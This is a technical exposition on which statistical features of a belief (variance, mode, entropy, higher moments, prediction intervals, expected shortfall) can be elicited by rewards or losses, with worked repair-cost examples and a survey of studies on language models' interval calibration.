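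If the designer knows that every belief in the class has mean c, the reward −(r − (y − c)²)² elicits the variance, because the variance is then the mean of (y − c)², a fixed function of the outcome. This is consistent with Osband's condition, since mixing beliefs with equal means adds no disagreement term. For the repair, c = 4.3 gives the correct report of 14.61. If the designer mistakenly uses c = 3, the best report becomes 14.61 + 1.3² = 16.3, and the reward does not reveal the error.

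Other restrictions on the class work for different reasons. Counts of rare, independent events often follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If all of a model's beliefs are Poisson distributions, ordinary squared error, which elicits the mean, also elicits the variance. The repair belief is not Poisson, and under the same reward a model that holds it reports 4.3, which is the belief's mean but less than a third of its variance.

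Whether a feature is elicitable thus depends on the class of beliefs as well as the feature. A reward that elicits a feature for one class also elicits it for every class contained in that one, and a proof that no reward can do so for one class also holds for every class that contains it. When statisticians call the variance "not elicitable" without naming a class, they mean, as Brehmer explains, that it fails for any reasonably rich class, and how rich the class must be is a matter of judgment. A designer who relies on a restriction needs some evidence that the model's beliefs satisfy it, because the reward elicits a different feature if they don't.

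### When convex level sets are enough

Osband's condition can rule a feature out, but on its own it can't establish that a reward exists. Steinwart and colleagues prove that for well-behaved features it can. Their theorem covers features that consist of a single number, and beliefs that have bounded densities with respect to some fixed finite measure. Lists of probabilities for finitely many outcomes, like those for the repair, are a special case. The feature must also meet two conditions:

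- It is continuous, so a small enough change in the probabilities changes its value only slightly.
- It is strictly locally non-constant. Unless a belief's value lies at an end of the feature's range, some arbitrarily small change in the density raises the value and another lowers it.

Under these conditions, three statements are equivalent: the feature has convex level sets, it has an identification function, and it is elicitable. The theorem also guarantees that an order-sensitive reward exists.

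For outcomes on a bounded interval, the variance meets both extra conditions. It falls when a little probability moves toward the mean and rises when a little moves toward the extremes. Only its level sets prevent a reward from eliciting it.

The hardest part of the proof is constructing an identification function from convex level sets. The first step is to show that, for any value t, the beliefs with feature values below t form a convex set. Suppose two beliefs p and q have values below t but some mixture of them has a value of t or more. The values of p and q must differ, since otherwise the mixture would share their value, so let q have the higher one. The feature changes continuously from p to the mixture, starting below q's value and ending above it, so some belief p* along the way has exactly q's value. The mixture lies between p* and q. Since p* and q are in the same level set, which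 is convex, the mixture must also have q's value, contradicting the assumption that its value is t or more. The same argument shows that the beliefs with values above t form a convex set.

The second step separates these two sets. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, under suitable conditions, a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can be placed between two convex sets that do not overlap. In the space of beliefs, a hyperplane consists of all beliefs under which some function of the outcome, here called V(t, y), has expected value zero. The expected value is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. Because the feature is strictly locally non-constant, a belief whose feature value is t has neighbors on both sides, so it must lie on the hyperplane. With some further work, one can show that no other belief does. V is therefore an identification function, and integrating it over the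 reports gives a reward.

The repair triangle shows the construction for the mean at t = 4.3. The boundary is the segment described earlier, and the function V = 4.3 − y equals 3.3, 1.3 and −5.7 at the three corners. The first two corners have means below 4.3, and the third has a mean above it. For the variance at t = 0, the level set is just the three corners, and no straight line contains all of them.

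Nicolas Lambert had proposed most of this argument earlier. Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in the step that combines the separate functions for each t into one integrable function. They replaced it with a longer proof.

The theorem also applies to machine learning. A model can learn to predict a feature directly by minimizing its average loss if and only if the feature is elicitable. If developers train a model in some other way but use an average loss to choose its settings or judge its predictions, they still need that loss to elicit the feature they want.

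### The peak of a continuous distribution

The mode, or most likely value, shows what can go wrong without continuity. With finitely many outcomes, a reward of 1 for an exact match elicits the mode, apart from ties. On a continuous scale, the mode is where the density is highest, and that reward is useless because an exact match has probability zero whatever the model reports. The mode still passes Osband's test, because if two densities are both highest at r, so is any weighted average of them.

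Statisticians widely suspected that the continuous mode was not elicitable, but the usual method of proof did not apply to it. *The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) confirmed the suspicion, answering a question Gneiting had raised. This was the first proof that a feature with convex level sets can fail to be elicitable. It uses densities with a very tall, thin spike. The spike determines the mode, but it can hold so little probability that a sample of any given size will probably miss it.

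Excluding such spikes doesn't make the mode elicitable. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) raise the objection that real forecasts rarely contain spikes, then show that the mode remains non-elicitable even if every belief has a continuous density with only one local peak.

The proof uses densities that are almost flat. Suppose a reward elicits the mode, and take any interval that contains both 1 and 2. If a density is nearly uniform on the interval with a slight peak at 1, reporting 1 must have a higher expected reward than reporting 2. If the slight peak is at 2 instead, reporting 2 must have the higher expected reward. As both densities approach the uniform one, these inequalities imply that the two reports have the same total reward over the interval.

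This holds for every interval that contains 1 and 2. Extending the interval from [1, 2] to [1, b] keeps the two totals equal for every b, so the two reports must earn the same reward at almost every outcome above 2. Extending it downward shows the same for outcomes below 1. For an outcome y between 1 and 2, comparing with more distant reports shows that the reward can take only two values, one for all reports below y and one for all reports above it. Applying the flat densities again shows that these two values are equal. The reward therefore does not depend on the report, so it cannot elicit anything.

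The mode fails the continuity condition, because an arbitrarily small change to a nearly flat density can move its peak from 1 to 2. The mode isn't identifiable either. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) gives a short proof for densities that may have several bumps. Suppose two thirds of the probability is in a bump around 0 and one third is in a bump of the same shape around 4. The mode is 0, as it is for the first bump alone. An identification function for the report 0 would have expected value zero under the mixture and under the first bump, and so also under the second bump. It would then identify 0 as the mode of the second bump, whose mode is 4.

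A designer can still reward reports that fall within a fixed distance of the outcome. This elicits the midpoint of the most probable interval extending that distance on each side, and the midpoint approaches the mode as the distance shrinks. With limited data, the approximation can be poor. Heinrich simulated samples from a mixture of normal distributions with two peaks of different heights and chose the midpoint that captured the most data. Dearborn and Frongillo report that for each of six tolerances, from 0.5 down to 0.001, the chosen midpoint was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, fewer than the 500 or so expected from picking a peak at random. The success rate fell further when the tolerance dropped below 0.1, because a very narrow interval contains few observations and which interval captures the most depends largely on chance.

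### Entropy and other measures of uncertainty

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief without using distances between outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, it is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. The repair belief, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, has an entropy of 1.089.

Entropy also fails Osband's test. Mixing any two different beliefs with equal entropy produces a higher entropy, so no level set that contains more than one belief is convex. For example, certainty of a cost of 1 and certainty of a cost of 10 both have entropy 0, but their even mixture has entropy 0.693. The same happens with beliefs that aren't certain. Swapping the probabilities of the cheapest and the most expensive repair leaves the entropy at 1.089, but the even mixture of the original and swapped beliefs has entropy 1.096. Frongillo and Kash prove the stronger result that, within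 natural classes of reports, entropy is as hard to elicit as the whole distribution.

The variance and entropy fail the test for the same reason. Each is a *Bayes risk*, the lowest expected loss that a belief allows. The variance is the Bayes risk of squared error, and entropy is the Bayes risk of the logarithmic loss. When two beliefs have different best reports, any single report does worse than the best one under at least one of the beliefs. The Bayes risk of a mixture of the two is therefore higher than the average of their Bayes risks. If the two beliefs have equal Bayes risks, the mixture has a higher Bayes risk than either, so the Bayes risk fails the test.

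This rules out many natural measures of uncertainty or danger. One is expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst share of cases. Another is the probability a model gives to its most likely answer, if the model reports only that probability. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives "no" a probability of 0.9 should both report 0.9, but a model whose beliefs are an even mixture of theirs should report 0.5.

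Restricting the class of beliefs can make entropy elicitable too. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, entropy is 0.325 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and it peaks at 0.693 when q = 0.5. If the designer knows that q is at most 0.5, each value of entropy corresponds to exactly one q. The designer can then elicit entropy by converting each reported entropy into the matching q and applying a strictly proper reward for q. For normal beliefs with an unknown mean, however, entropy depends only on the variance and increases with it, so no reward elicits entropy, by the earlier argument about averages of normal distributions.

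### Features made of several numbers

Osband's proof works unchanged when a report consists of several numbers, so convex level sets are still necessary, but they are no longer sufficient, even for smooth features. Frongillo and Kash give an example with four outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to p₄. The feature is the pair (p₃, p₁ + p₂p₃). The level set for the report (a, b) contains the beliefs with p₃ = a and p₁ + ap₂ = b. Both equations are linear, so the level set is convex and the feature even has an identification function. Yet no twice-differentiable loss elicits the pair.

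If the report is a single number, the designer can choose the reward's slope at each report and integrate to get the reward. When the report has two numbers, the reward has a slope for each, and both slopes must be derivatives of the same function. So for every outcome, the first slope must change with the second number at the same rate as the second slope changes with the first number. In the example, a reward can meet this condition and make honest reports optimal only if it doesn't depend on the second number.

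Convex functions describe exactly which features a reward can elicit. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a linear function of the belief. The expected reward of the best report is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is a convex function of the belief. Each linear function touches this convex surface at the beliefs for which its report is best. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) uses this correspondence to derive properties that the level sets of every elicitable feature must have, including convexity. The correspondence doesn't provide a simple test of whether a given feature is elicitable, because one still has to find a convex surface that fits all the feature's level sets at once, or show that none exists.

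Nobody has found a general criterion for deciding whether a reward can elicit a feature made up of several numbers. Frongillo and Kash call this perhaps the most fundamental open question in the literature, and in 2024 Frongillo and Waggoner still discussed only steps toward an answer. Designers therefore rely on constructions for particular combinations, such as the mean together with the variance.

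## Asking for several numbers at once

No reward can elicit the variance of a belief if the model reports only that number. But the variance equals the mean of the squared outcome minus the square of the mean outcome, and a reward can elicit both of those means. In the earlier repair example, the cost is 1, 3 or 10 thousand dollars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that honestly reports 4.3 for the mean cost and 33.1 for the mean squared cost also reveals its variance, 33.1 − 4.3² = 14.61.

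### Two means and a change of labels

Suppose the model reports m for the mean and s for the mean square, and incurs the loss

(m − y)² + (s − y²)².

The first term depends only on m and the second only on s, so the model minimizes the sum by minimizing each term, which it does by reporting both numbers honestly. The same method works for any list of features that rewards can elicit one by one. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, point out that the designer can multiply each loss by any positive weight and add the results. To cover beliefs with very heavy tails, they replace squared error with the slower-growing Bregman loss that Gneiting uses for the mean.

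The designer may prefer to ask for the variance v directly. Osband's *revelation principle* allows this. If a report can be converted into another form and back without losing information, then a reward elicits the new form exactly when some reward elicits the old one. To score a report in the new form, the designer converts it back and applies the old reward. A report (m, v) converts to (m, v + m²), so the loss becomes

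(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²,

and for the repair its expected value is lowest at m = 4.3 and v = 14.61. The designer could also ask for the mean and the standard deviation. Frongillo and Kash give a stranger example, the mean plus the variance and the mean minus the variance. No reward elicits either of these numbers alone, but the two together determine the mean and the variance, so one reward elicits the pair.

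The principle applies only if the conversion can be reversed. Squaring the mean loses its sign, so the principle does not apply to the squared mean, which no reward can elicit on its own.

### Why a known mean is different from a reported one

The variance is *conditionally elicitable* given the mean, which means that for every value c, some reward elicits the variance among beliefs with mean c. One such reward is −(v − (y − c)²)². Susanne Emmer, Marie Kratz and Dirk Tasche introduced conditional elicitability in work on financial risk.

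It suggests a shortcut. The designer could elicit the mean with squared error and then use the reported m in place of c, which gives the loss

(m − y)² + (v − (y − m)²)².

For the repair, the best report under this loss is m = 5.66 and v = 16.47. Both numbers are wrong because the reported mean now determines how hard the second question is. The squared distances from the true mean, 4.3, to the three costs are 10.9, 1.7 and 32.5. From 5.66, they are 21.7, 7.1 and 18.8, which are closer together and so easier to predict. Moving m from 4.3 to 5.66 raises the expected value of the first term by 1.9 but lowers that of the second from 152 to 39. Frongillo and Kash warn against using the second term alone as a loss, which fails for the same reason. Honest reports minimize either loss only if the belief's third central moment, the expected value of (y − m)³ when m is the true mean, is zero, as it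 is for symmetric beliefs.

Conditional elicitability therefore does not guarantee joint elicitability. Another example is the pair (p₃, p₁ + p₂p₃), which no twice-differentiable loss elicits. If the designer knows that p₃ is, say, 0.2, then the second number is p₁ + 0.2p₂. This is the mean of a fixed function of the outcome, so squared error elicits it.

### A feature together with its lowest expected loss

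The loss built from two means works because the mean and variance can be computed from two features that rewards can elicit separately, and vice versa. Frongillo and Kash conjectured that all jointly elicitable features arise in this way. Fissler and Ziegel refuted the conjecture by showing that one reward can elicit expected shortfall together with a quantile. Their loss for this pair led Frongillo and Kash to a general theorem about Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss achievable under a given belief.

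Start with a loss L(a, y) that elicits some feature, where a is the report. Ask the model for a second number r as well, and use the loss

L′(a, y) + H(r) + h(r)(L(a, y) − r).

Here h is any function that is positive and strictly decreasing over the values r can take, and H is its integral. The term L′ is zero or any loss whose expected value is also lowest when a is the true feature value. By the theorem, the best report is the true feature value for a and the Bayes risk of L for r.

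To prove it, set L′ to zero and write ℓ(a) for the expected value of L(a, Y) under the model's belief. The expected loss of the report (a, r) is then

H(r) + h(r)(ℓ(a) − r).

This is the height at ℓ(a) of the tangent to the curve H at r. Because h is strictly decreasing, H bends downward everywhere, and the tangent lies above the curve except where they touch. For any fixed a, the best r is therefore ℓ(a), which makes the expected loss H(ℓ(a)). Because h is positive, H is increasing, so the model does best by minimizing ℓ(a). Only the true feature value does that, and r is then the Bayes risk. Adding L′ doesn't change the best a or r, since the same a minimizes L′.

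Choosing the second number, r, is like choosing an insurance contract. If losses are positive, reporting a smaller r lowers the fixed penalty, H(r) − r h(r), but raises the penalty for each unit of actual loss, h(r), so a small r is a good choice only if the model's expected loss is small.

### The mean and the variance again

With squared error as L, the feature is the mean and the Bayes risk is the variance. For beliefs with positive variance, the designer can choose h(v) = 1/v, whose integral is log v. The loss is then

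log v + (m − y)²/v − 1.

Apart from constants, this is the logarithmic loss for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The theorem shows that this loss elicits the mean and variance of any belief whose variance is positive and finite, whether or not the belief is normal. The table gives expected losses for the repair.

| Reported mean | Reported variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
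| 4.3 | 14.61 (both honest) | 2.68 |
| 4.3 | 5 | 3.53 |
| 4.3 | 30 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 14.61 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 16.30 | 2.79 |

If the model happens to report a mean of 3, its best second number, v, is 16.30, the squared error it should expect from that answer. In training, a model whose predictions are still poor therefore learns to report a large v, even for outcomes that a better model could predict accurately.

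Every valid choice of h elicits the same pair, but some are impractical. Frongillo and Kash use h(v) = e^(−v) as an example. At the repair's true variance, this function equals 0.00000045, so the loss would hardly change with errors near the right answer. With h(v) = 1/v, converting the costs from thousands of dollars to dollars only adds a constant to the loss. But an error of d in the mean raises the expected loss by just d²/v, which is small when v is large. Choosing (m − y)² as L′ adds a further d², whatever the value of v.

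A third option is h(v) = C − v for some large constant C, which gives the loss v²/2 + (C − v)(m − y)². Frongillo and Kash prove that losses of this kind are convex in the two reports together when the original loss is bounded and curves upward strongly enough. If all costs and reported means lie between 1 and 10, C = 243 is large enough. A convex loss has no false local minimum where training could get stuck.

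The theorem does not give every loss that works. For example, the loss built earlier from the mean and mean square elicits the same pair but has a different form.

Other choices of L give other pairs. The pinball loss gives a quantile and expected shortfall, and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer gives the most likely answer and the probability that it is wrong. The loss for an expectile gives the expectile and a measure of spread that Frongillo and Kash call the variantile, which weights outcomes above and below the expectile differently.

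The theorem also extends to weighted sums and differences of Bayes risks. For example, if the outcome records both the cost and the hours of a repair, their covariance is a quarter of the variance of their sum minus a quarter of the variance of their difference. Because the second variance is subtracted, a model could gain from giving a bad answer about the mean of the difference. The designer removes that incentive by adding a large enough squared-error penalty for that mean. One reward then elicits the covariance and the means of the sum and the difference.

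### Counting the numbers a feature needs

A model can always report its whole distribution, so Frongillo and Kash argue that the useful question about a feature is how many numbers the model must report. The *elicitation complexity* of a feature is the smallest k for which some reward elicits k numbers from which the feature can be computed. For example, the squared mean has complexity 1.

Unless the definition restricts which lists count, every feature has complexity 1 and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. For example, two probabilities determine a belief about the three repair costs, and a model could pack them into one number by alternating their digits, so that 0.45 and 0.32 become 0.4352. The designer could unpack the digits and apply the logarithmic reward, and by the revelation principle this reward elicits the packed number. Even a distribution on a continuous scale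 fits into one real number. The distribution is determined by the probability of an outcome at or below each fraction. Because there are only countably many fractions, a result from set theory lets us encode each such list of probabilities as a different real number.

Nobody could train a model to use such a code. The number 0.43 stands for probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while 0.429999 stands for 0.499 and 0.299, so changing the report by one millionth changes the first probability by almost a tenth.

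The usual restriction is that the list must be *identifiable*, meaning that a list of k numbers has k identification functions whose expected values are all zero exactly when the whole list is right. Nearly all the features that statisticians use meet this condition. Each expected value is a linear function of the belief, so the beliefs that share a report form a flat set with at most k fewer dimensions than the set of all beliefs. The digit code for the repair is not identifiable, because it gives each belief in a two-dimensional triangle its own number, whereas a single linear equation that holds at a point inside the triangle also holds along a whole segment through that point.

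The table gives the complexity of several features with respect to identifiable reports. The values assume a class of beliefs broad enough to rule out shortcuts, such as the variance always equaling the mean.

| Feature | Numbers needed | A report that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, quantile or expectile | 1 | The feature itself |
| Variance | 2 | Mean and variance |
| Expected shortfall | 2 | Expected shortfall and a quantile |
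| k different quantiles | k | The k quantiles |
| Entropy, n possible outcomes | n − 1 | All probabilities but one |
| Entropy, continuous outcomes | Infinite | The whole distribution |
| Mode, continuous outcomes | Infinite | The whole distribution |

With n possible outcomes, n − 1 numbers are enough to elicit any feature, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so n − 1 of them determine the whole belief. For the three repair costs, asking for the mean and variance takes two numbers, as many as asking for the whole belief. With 100 possible costs, eliciting the variance still takes two numbers, but eliciting the entropy takes 99.

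The lower bounds for the variance and entropy start from Osband's condition. Suppose that an elicitable report determines the variance, and that two beliefs lead to the same report. By this condition, every mixture of the two also leads to that report, so it has the same variance. Mixing beliefs with equal variances but different means would give a higher variance, so the two beliefs must have the same mean. Any elicitable report that determines the variance therefore also determines the mean. In the repair triangle, the mean and variance together pick out a single belief, but one identifying equation leaves a segment of beliefs, so one number is not enough to determine the variance.

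The same argument works for every Bayes risk. A report that determines the lowest expected loss must also determine the feature that the loss elicits. Entropy is the lowest expected logarithmic loss, and that loss elicits the whole distribution, so any report that determines the entropy must also determine the whole distribution. The same is true of the sum of the squared probabilities, another common measure of how concentrated a belief is.

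Other definitions of complexity give different counts. In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham required that a reward be able to elicit each number in the list separately. Under their definition, the probability of the most likely of n answers has complexity n − 1. Frongillo and Kash slightly widen the allowed reports to include answers chosen from a finite list, which reduces the complexity to 2 (the answer and its probability). Fissler and Ziegel require the feature itself to be on the list, which raises the complexity of the squared mean from 1 to 2.

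### The mode needs infinitely many

Dearborn and Frongillo prove that no finite identifiable list determines the mode of a continuous distribution. Their argument uses densities made of separate bumps of the same shape. Suppose a report has k numbers, and take a density with more than k + 1 bumps of nearly equal height, the first being the tallest. The k identification functions must each have expected value zero, which gives k linear equations in the heights. With the first height fixed, more than k others can vary, so some change to them keeps all k equations satisfied. Increasing this change, or its opposite, makes another bump the tallest before any height becomes negative. Rescaling the heights to total 1 then gives a density with the same report but a different mode.

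For example, suppose the report is the mean, and the density has bumps at 0, 4 and 8 with weights 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The mean is 3.8 and the mode is 0. If we raise the middle weight to 0.372, lower the last to 0.308 and divide all three by their new total of 1.04, the mean is still 3.8 but the mode is now 4. Asking for more numbers rules out this particular change, but a density with more bumps then allows another change that moves the mode and leaves all the reported numbers the same.

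The result holds even if every belief is a mixture of normal distributions with the same variance. It also covers the midpoint of the most probable interval of a given width, which is not identifiable even though a reward can elicit it directly. In this case, the complexity therefore measures a practical difficulty that the definition of "elicitable" leaves out. When Dearborn and Frongillo repeated Heinrich's simulation, the midpoint chosen from the data was usually closer to the wrong peak than to the true midpoint.

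### Skewness, kurtosis and higher moments

The nth central moment of a belief is the mean of (y − m)ⁿ, where m is the belief's mean. The second central moment is the variance. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis, which is large for beliefs with heavy tails, is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance.

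A reward can elicit the mean and the variance together. For n of 3 or more, however, Frongillo and Kash (2015) proved in *On Elicitation Complexity and Conditional Elicitation* that no twice-differentiable loss that meets a further regularity condition elicits both the mean m and the nth central moment c. Two equations still identify the pair, since the expected values of y − m and (y − m)ⁿ − c are both zero only when both numbers are right. A reward can also elicit the nth central moment once the designer knows the mean, so this is another case in which conditional elicitability does not lead to joint elicitability.

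Their proof left open whether some other short list might determine the moment. The means of y, y², and so on up to yⁿ always determine it, so n numbers are enough. Frongillo and Kash conjectured that no shorter list would work, and in 2024 Frongillo and Waggoner still listed the question as open. They explained that the main tools for lower bounds rely on the number of identifying equations, and here two equations are enough.

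Jia (October 2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that eliciting the nth central moment requires a model to report exactly n numbers, for every n ≥ 2. Skewness requires three and kurtosis four. Two equations identify the 20th central moment together with the mean, but eliciting it requires 20 numbers. Jia used OpenAI's Codex to help develop the argument and check the proof.

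The theorem covers beliefs about n + 1 distinct numerical outcomes, all with positive probability. It holds on every open convex set of such beliefs, however small, so a designer who knows roughly what the model believes still needs n numbers. It extends to any convex class of beliefs, including continuous distributions, in which the first n moments are finite and no fixed linear equation connects them. It settles the 2015 conjecture on these domains. The list can be any identifiable list that some reward elicits, and neither the reward nor the report has to be continuous.

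The case n = 3 shows how the proof works. With four possible outcomes, three coordinates describe a belief: the means x₁, x₂ and x₃ of y, y² and y³. The third central moment is x₃ − 3x₁x₂ + 2x₁³. Suppose a report of two numbers determined this moment.

1. Two linear equations in three dimensions leave at least a line, so every report is shared by a whole segment of beliefs.
2. All beliefs on a segment have the same mean. If the mean changed by d from one end to the other, the third central moment would vary along the segment as a cubic polynomial with leading coefficient 2d³. It has to be constant, so d is zero.
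3. With the mean fixed at m, the third central moment is constant only if x₃ rises by 3m whenever x₂ rises by 1. Segments with different means therefore point in different directions.
4. The highest expected reward is a convex function of the belief. It is linear along each segment, where one report is best throughout, and bends between beliefs with different reports. Three slopes, one for each coordinate, describe each linear function that touches it from below. Jia shows that some of these triples of slopes form a smooth two-dimensional sheet, and that the sheet at each point is perpendicular to the matching segment.
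5. The mean is constant on every segment, so the direction in which only the first slope changes always lies within the sheet. One can therefore move along the sheet in a straight line by changing that slope alone, and the sheet does not tilt along the way. But the mean of the matching beliefs changes, so the segments turn. The sheet would have to be perpendicular to two different directions at once, which is impossible for a two-dimensional sheet in three dimensions.

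Frongillo and Kash had already found the second step, and Jia's main addition is the sheet of slopes. For general n, comparing n − 1 different means leads to the same contradiction. Jia extends the result to skewness and kurtosis by showing that, within some small region of beliefs, any report that determines one of them also determines the corresponding central moment.

How many numbers the model must report can depend on how many outcomes are possible. The repair has only three possible costs, so two numbers determine the whole distribution, including its skewness. If a cost of 5 is also possible, the model must report three numbers to determine the skewness, for instance the means of the cost, its square and its cube. With a fifth possible cost, it must report four numbers to determine the kurtosis.

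Jia also proves the bound without the identifiability condition if the loss and the best report both vary smoothly, or if the loss is made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Digit codes meet none of these conditions, so the theorem does not rule them out. It also does not apply to rewards that compare a report with several independent outcomes, which can elicit some central moments with fewer numbers.

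## Prediction intervals and tail risk

To learn how uncertain a forecast is, people usually ask for a range that will probably contain the outcome, or for a figure that shows how bad the outcome could be. They rarely ask for a variance. Rewards can elicit the answers to only some versions of these questions.

### Three kinds of prediction interval

A 90% prediction interval is a range that contains the outcome with probability 0.9. Many ranges usually fit this description, because a model can give up some probability at one end of the range and add the same amount at the other. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, study three more specific requests:

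- The *equal-tailed* interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile.
- The *shortest* interval is the narrowest range that contains the outcome with probability at least 0.9.
- The *modal* interval has a fixed length and lies where it is most likely to contain the outcome.

The equal-tailed interval is a pair of quantiles, so a designer can elicit it by adding two pinball losses. Let β be the probability of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Multiplying the sum of the two losses by 2/β gives the *interval score*, which Winkler introduced in 1972. For an interval from a to b and an outcome y, it is

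(b − a) + (2/β) max(a − y, 0) + (2/β) max(y − b, 0).

This score is a loss, so lower is better. It equals the width of the interval plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it.

The table gives expected scores for 60% intervals in the repair example, where the cost is 1, 3 or 10 thousand dollars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Interval | Width | Probability of containing the cost | Expected interval score |
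|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 10 | 7 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The shortest 60% interval is 1 to 3, but the interval score rewards reporting 1 to 10, because the 0.2-quantile is 1 and the 0.8-quantile is 10. This honest 60% interval always contains the cost, so its coverage is 100%. Brehmer and Gneiting warn that when only a few outcomes are possible, a test that compares coverage with the stated level can reject correct forecasts.

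Losses for the two quantiles other than the interval score also elicit the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the interval score is essentially the only such loss that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when you add the same amount to the outcome and both endpoints.

No reward elicits the shortest interval for broad classes of beliefs, even though the shortest interval passes Osband's test when outcomes are continuous. For example, suppose two beliefs both spread 10% of their probability evenly between 2 and 5. The first spreads the other 90% evenly between 0 and 1, and the second spreads it evenly between 0 and 2. Their shortest 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. If the two are mixed and the second gets a weight of one in a million, the range from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 90%. The mixture has so little probability between 1 and 2 that the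 interval has to extend all the way to 2 to make up the difference.

The correct report therefore jumps as soon as the second belief has any weight. Expected rewards can't jump, because they are linear in the belief. If reporting "0 to 1" beats "0 to 2" under the first belief, it still does after a small enough change to that belief. But a reward that elicited the shortest interval would have to favor "0 to 2" immediately.

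Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to less artificial beliefs, but they leave open whether any reward can elicit the shortest interval when all beliefs are mixtures of normal distributions. If every belief is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one, so the interval score elicits it.

A reward of 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise elicits the modal interval. Brehmer and Gneiting show that for rich classes of beliefs this is essentially the only reward that does, whereas large families of rewards elicit means and quantiles. So if a designer makes the reward more gradual to help training, as in the study of transit delays, it no longer elicits the modal interval.

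### Intervals stated by language models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The correct answers became public between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from the preceding months.

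No model's intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000.

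Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on logarithms so that questions with large answers would not dominate the average. An interval from 100 to 200 then has a width of 0.69, and an answer of 400 adds a penalty of 13.9. This score still elicits the equal-tailed interval, because taking logarithms preserves quantiles. It also reveals differences that coverage does not measure. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed 32% of the answers.

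The models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their midpoints were further off. More reasoning helped some models. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% and improved its score from 7.45 to 6.74, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

Qin and Andriushchenko describe the task as giving an interval that contains the answer with the stated probability. The score rewards only the equal-tailed interval, so a model that honestly reported its shortest interval would lose points even though it also fits that description. This could affect the ranking by score, but it can't explain the low coverage, since both kinds of interval should contain the answer at least 90% of the time.

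An earlier paper, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), examined how often intervals contain the answer as their stated probability changes. It used estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Across small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. The table shows the coverage for GPT-4o-mini with two methods. One asks the model for an interval, and the other builds a range from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

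| Target level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more certainty hardly changed the coverage of the stated intervals. The model's answer probabilities were more spread out than its stated intervals, so at least part of the overconfidence comes from how the model turns its uncertainty into an interval. Better coverage did not always mean a better interval score. At the 90% level, the method based on answer probabilities scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for the stated intervals (lower is better).

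Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers each query from a random slice of its distribution, containing a fixed share of the probability, as if that slice were the whole distribution. Coverage would then level off at that share, as it does here. If they are right, the designer can recover the correct 90% interval by querying the model many times and taking the 0.05-quantile of the lower ends and the 0.95-quantile of the upper ends.

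They also corrected the intervals using *conformal prediction*, which doesn't rely on this explanation. They measured how far the correct answers fell outside the intervals on separate questions, then widened every new interval by the amount that would have given the right coverage on those questions. This brought coverage close to the target and cut GPT-4o-mini's score at the 99% level from 238 to 109. The method guarantees coverage only on average across questions. Adding the same amount to every interval can leave the intervals too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones.

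Developers could also use the interval score as a training reward. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains language models on a related but simpler reward, which falls as the absolute error of a single estimate grows. During training, a component called the critic learns to predict the reward, and its prediction then serves as a confidence measure. If the reward is minus the absolute error, the best estimate is the median, and an accurate critic predicts the expected error. Those two numbers measure location and spread, but they don't determine the ends of an interval.

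### Expected shortfall and its quantile

Banks call a high quantile of their losses the *value at risk*. It is elicitable, but it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. The *expected shortfall* at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases, so it reflects the size of those losses.

For the repair at α = 0.5, the worst half of the probability is the 0.3 on a cost of 10 plus 0.2 taken from the 0.3 on a cost of 3. The expected shortfall is therefore (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3)/0.5 = 7.2. If the most expensive repair cost 20, the expected shortfall would rise to 13.2, while the median would stay at 3.

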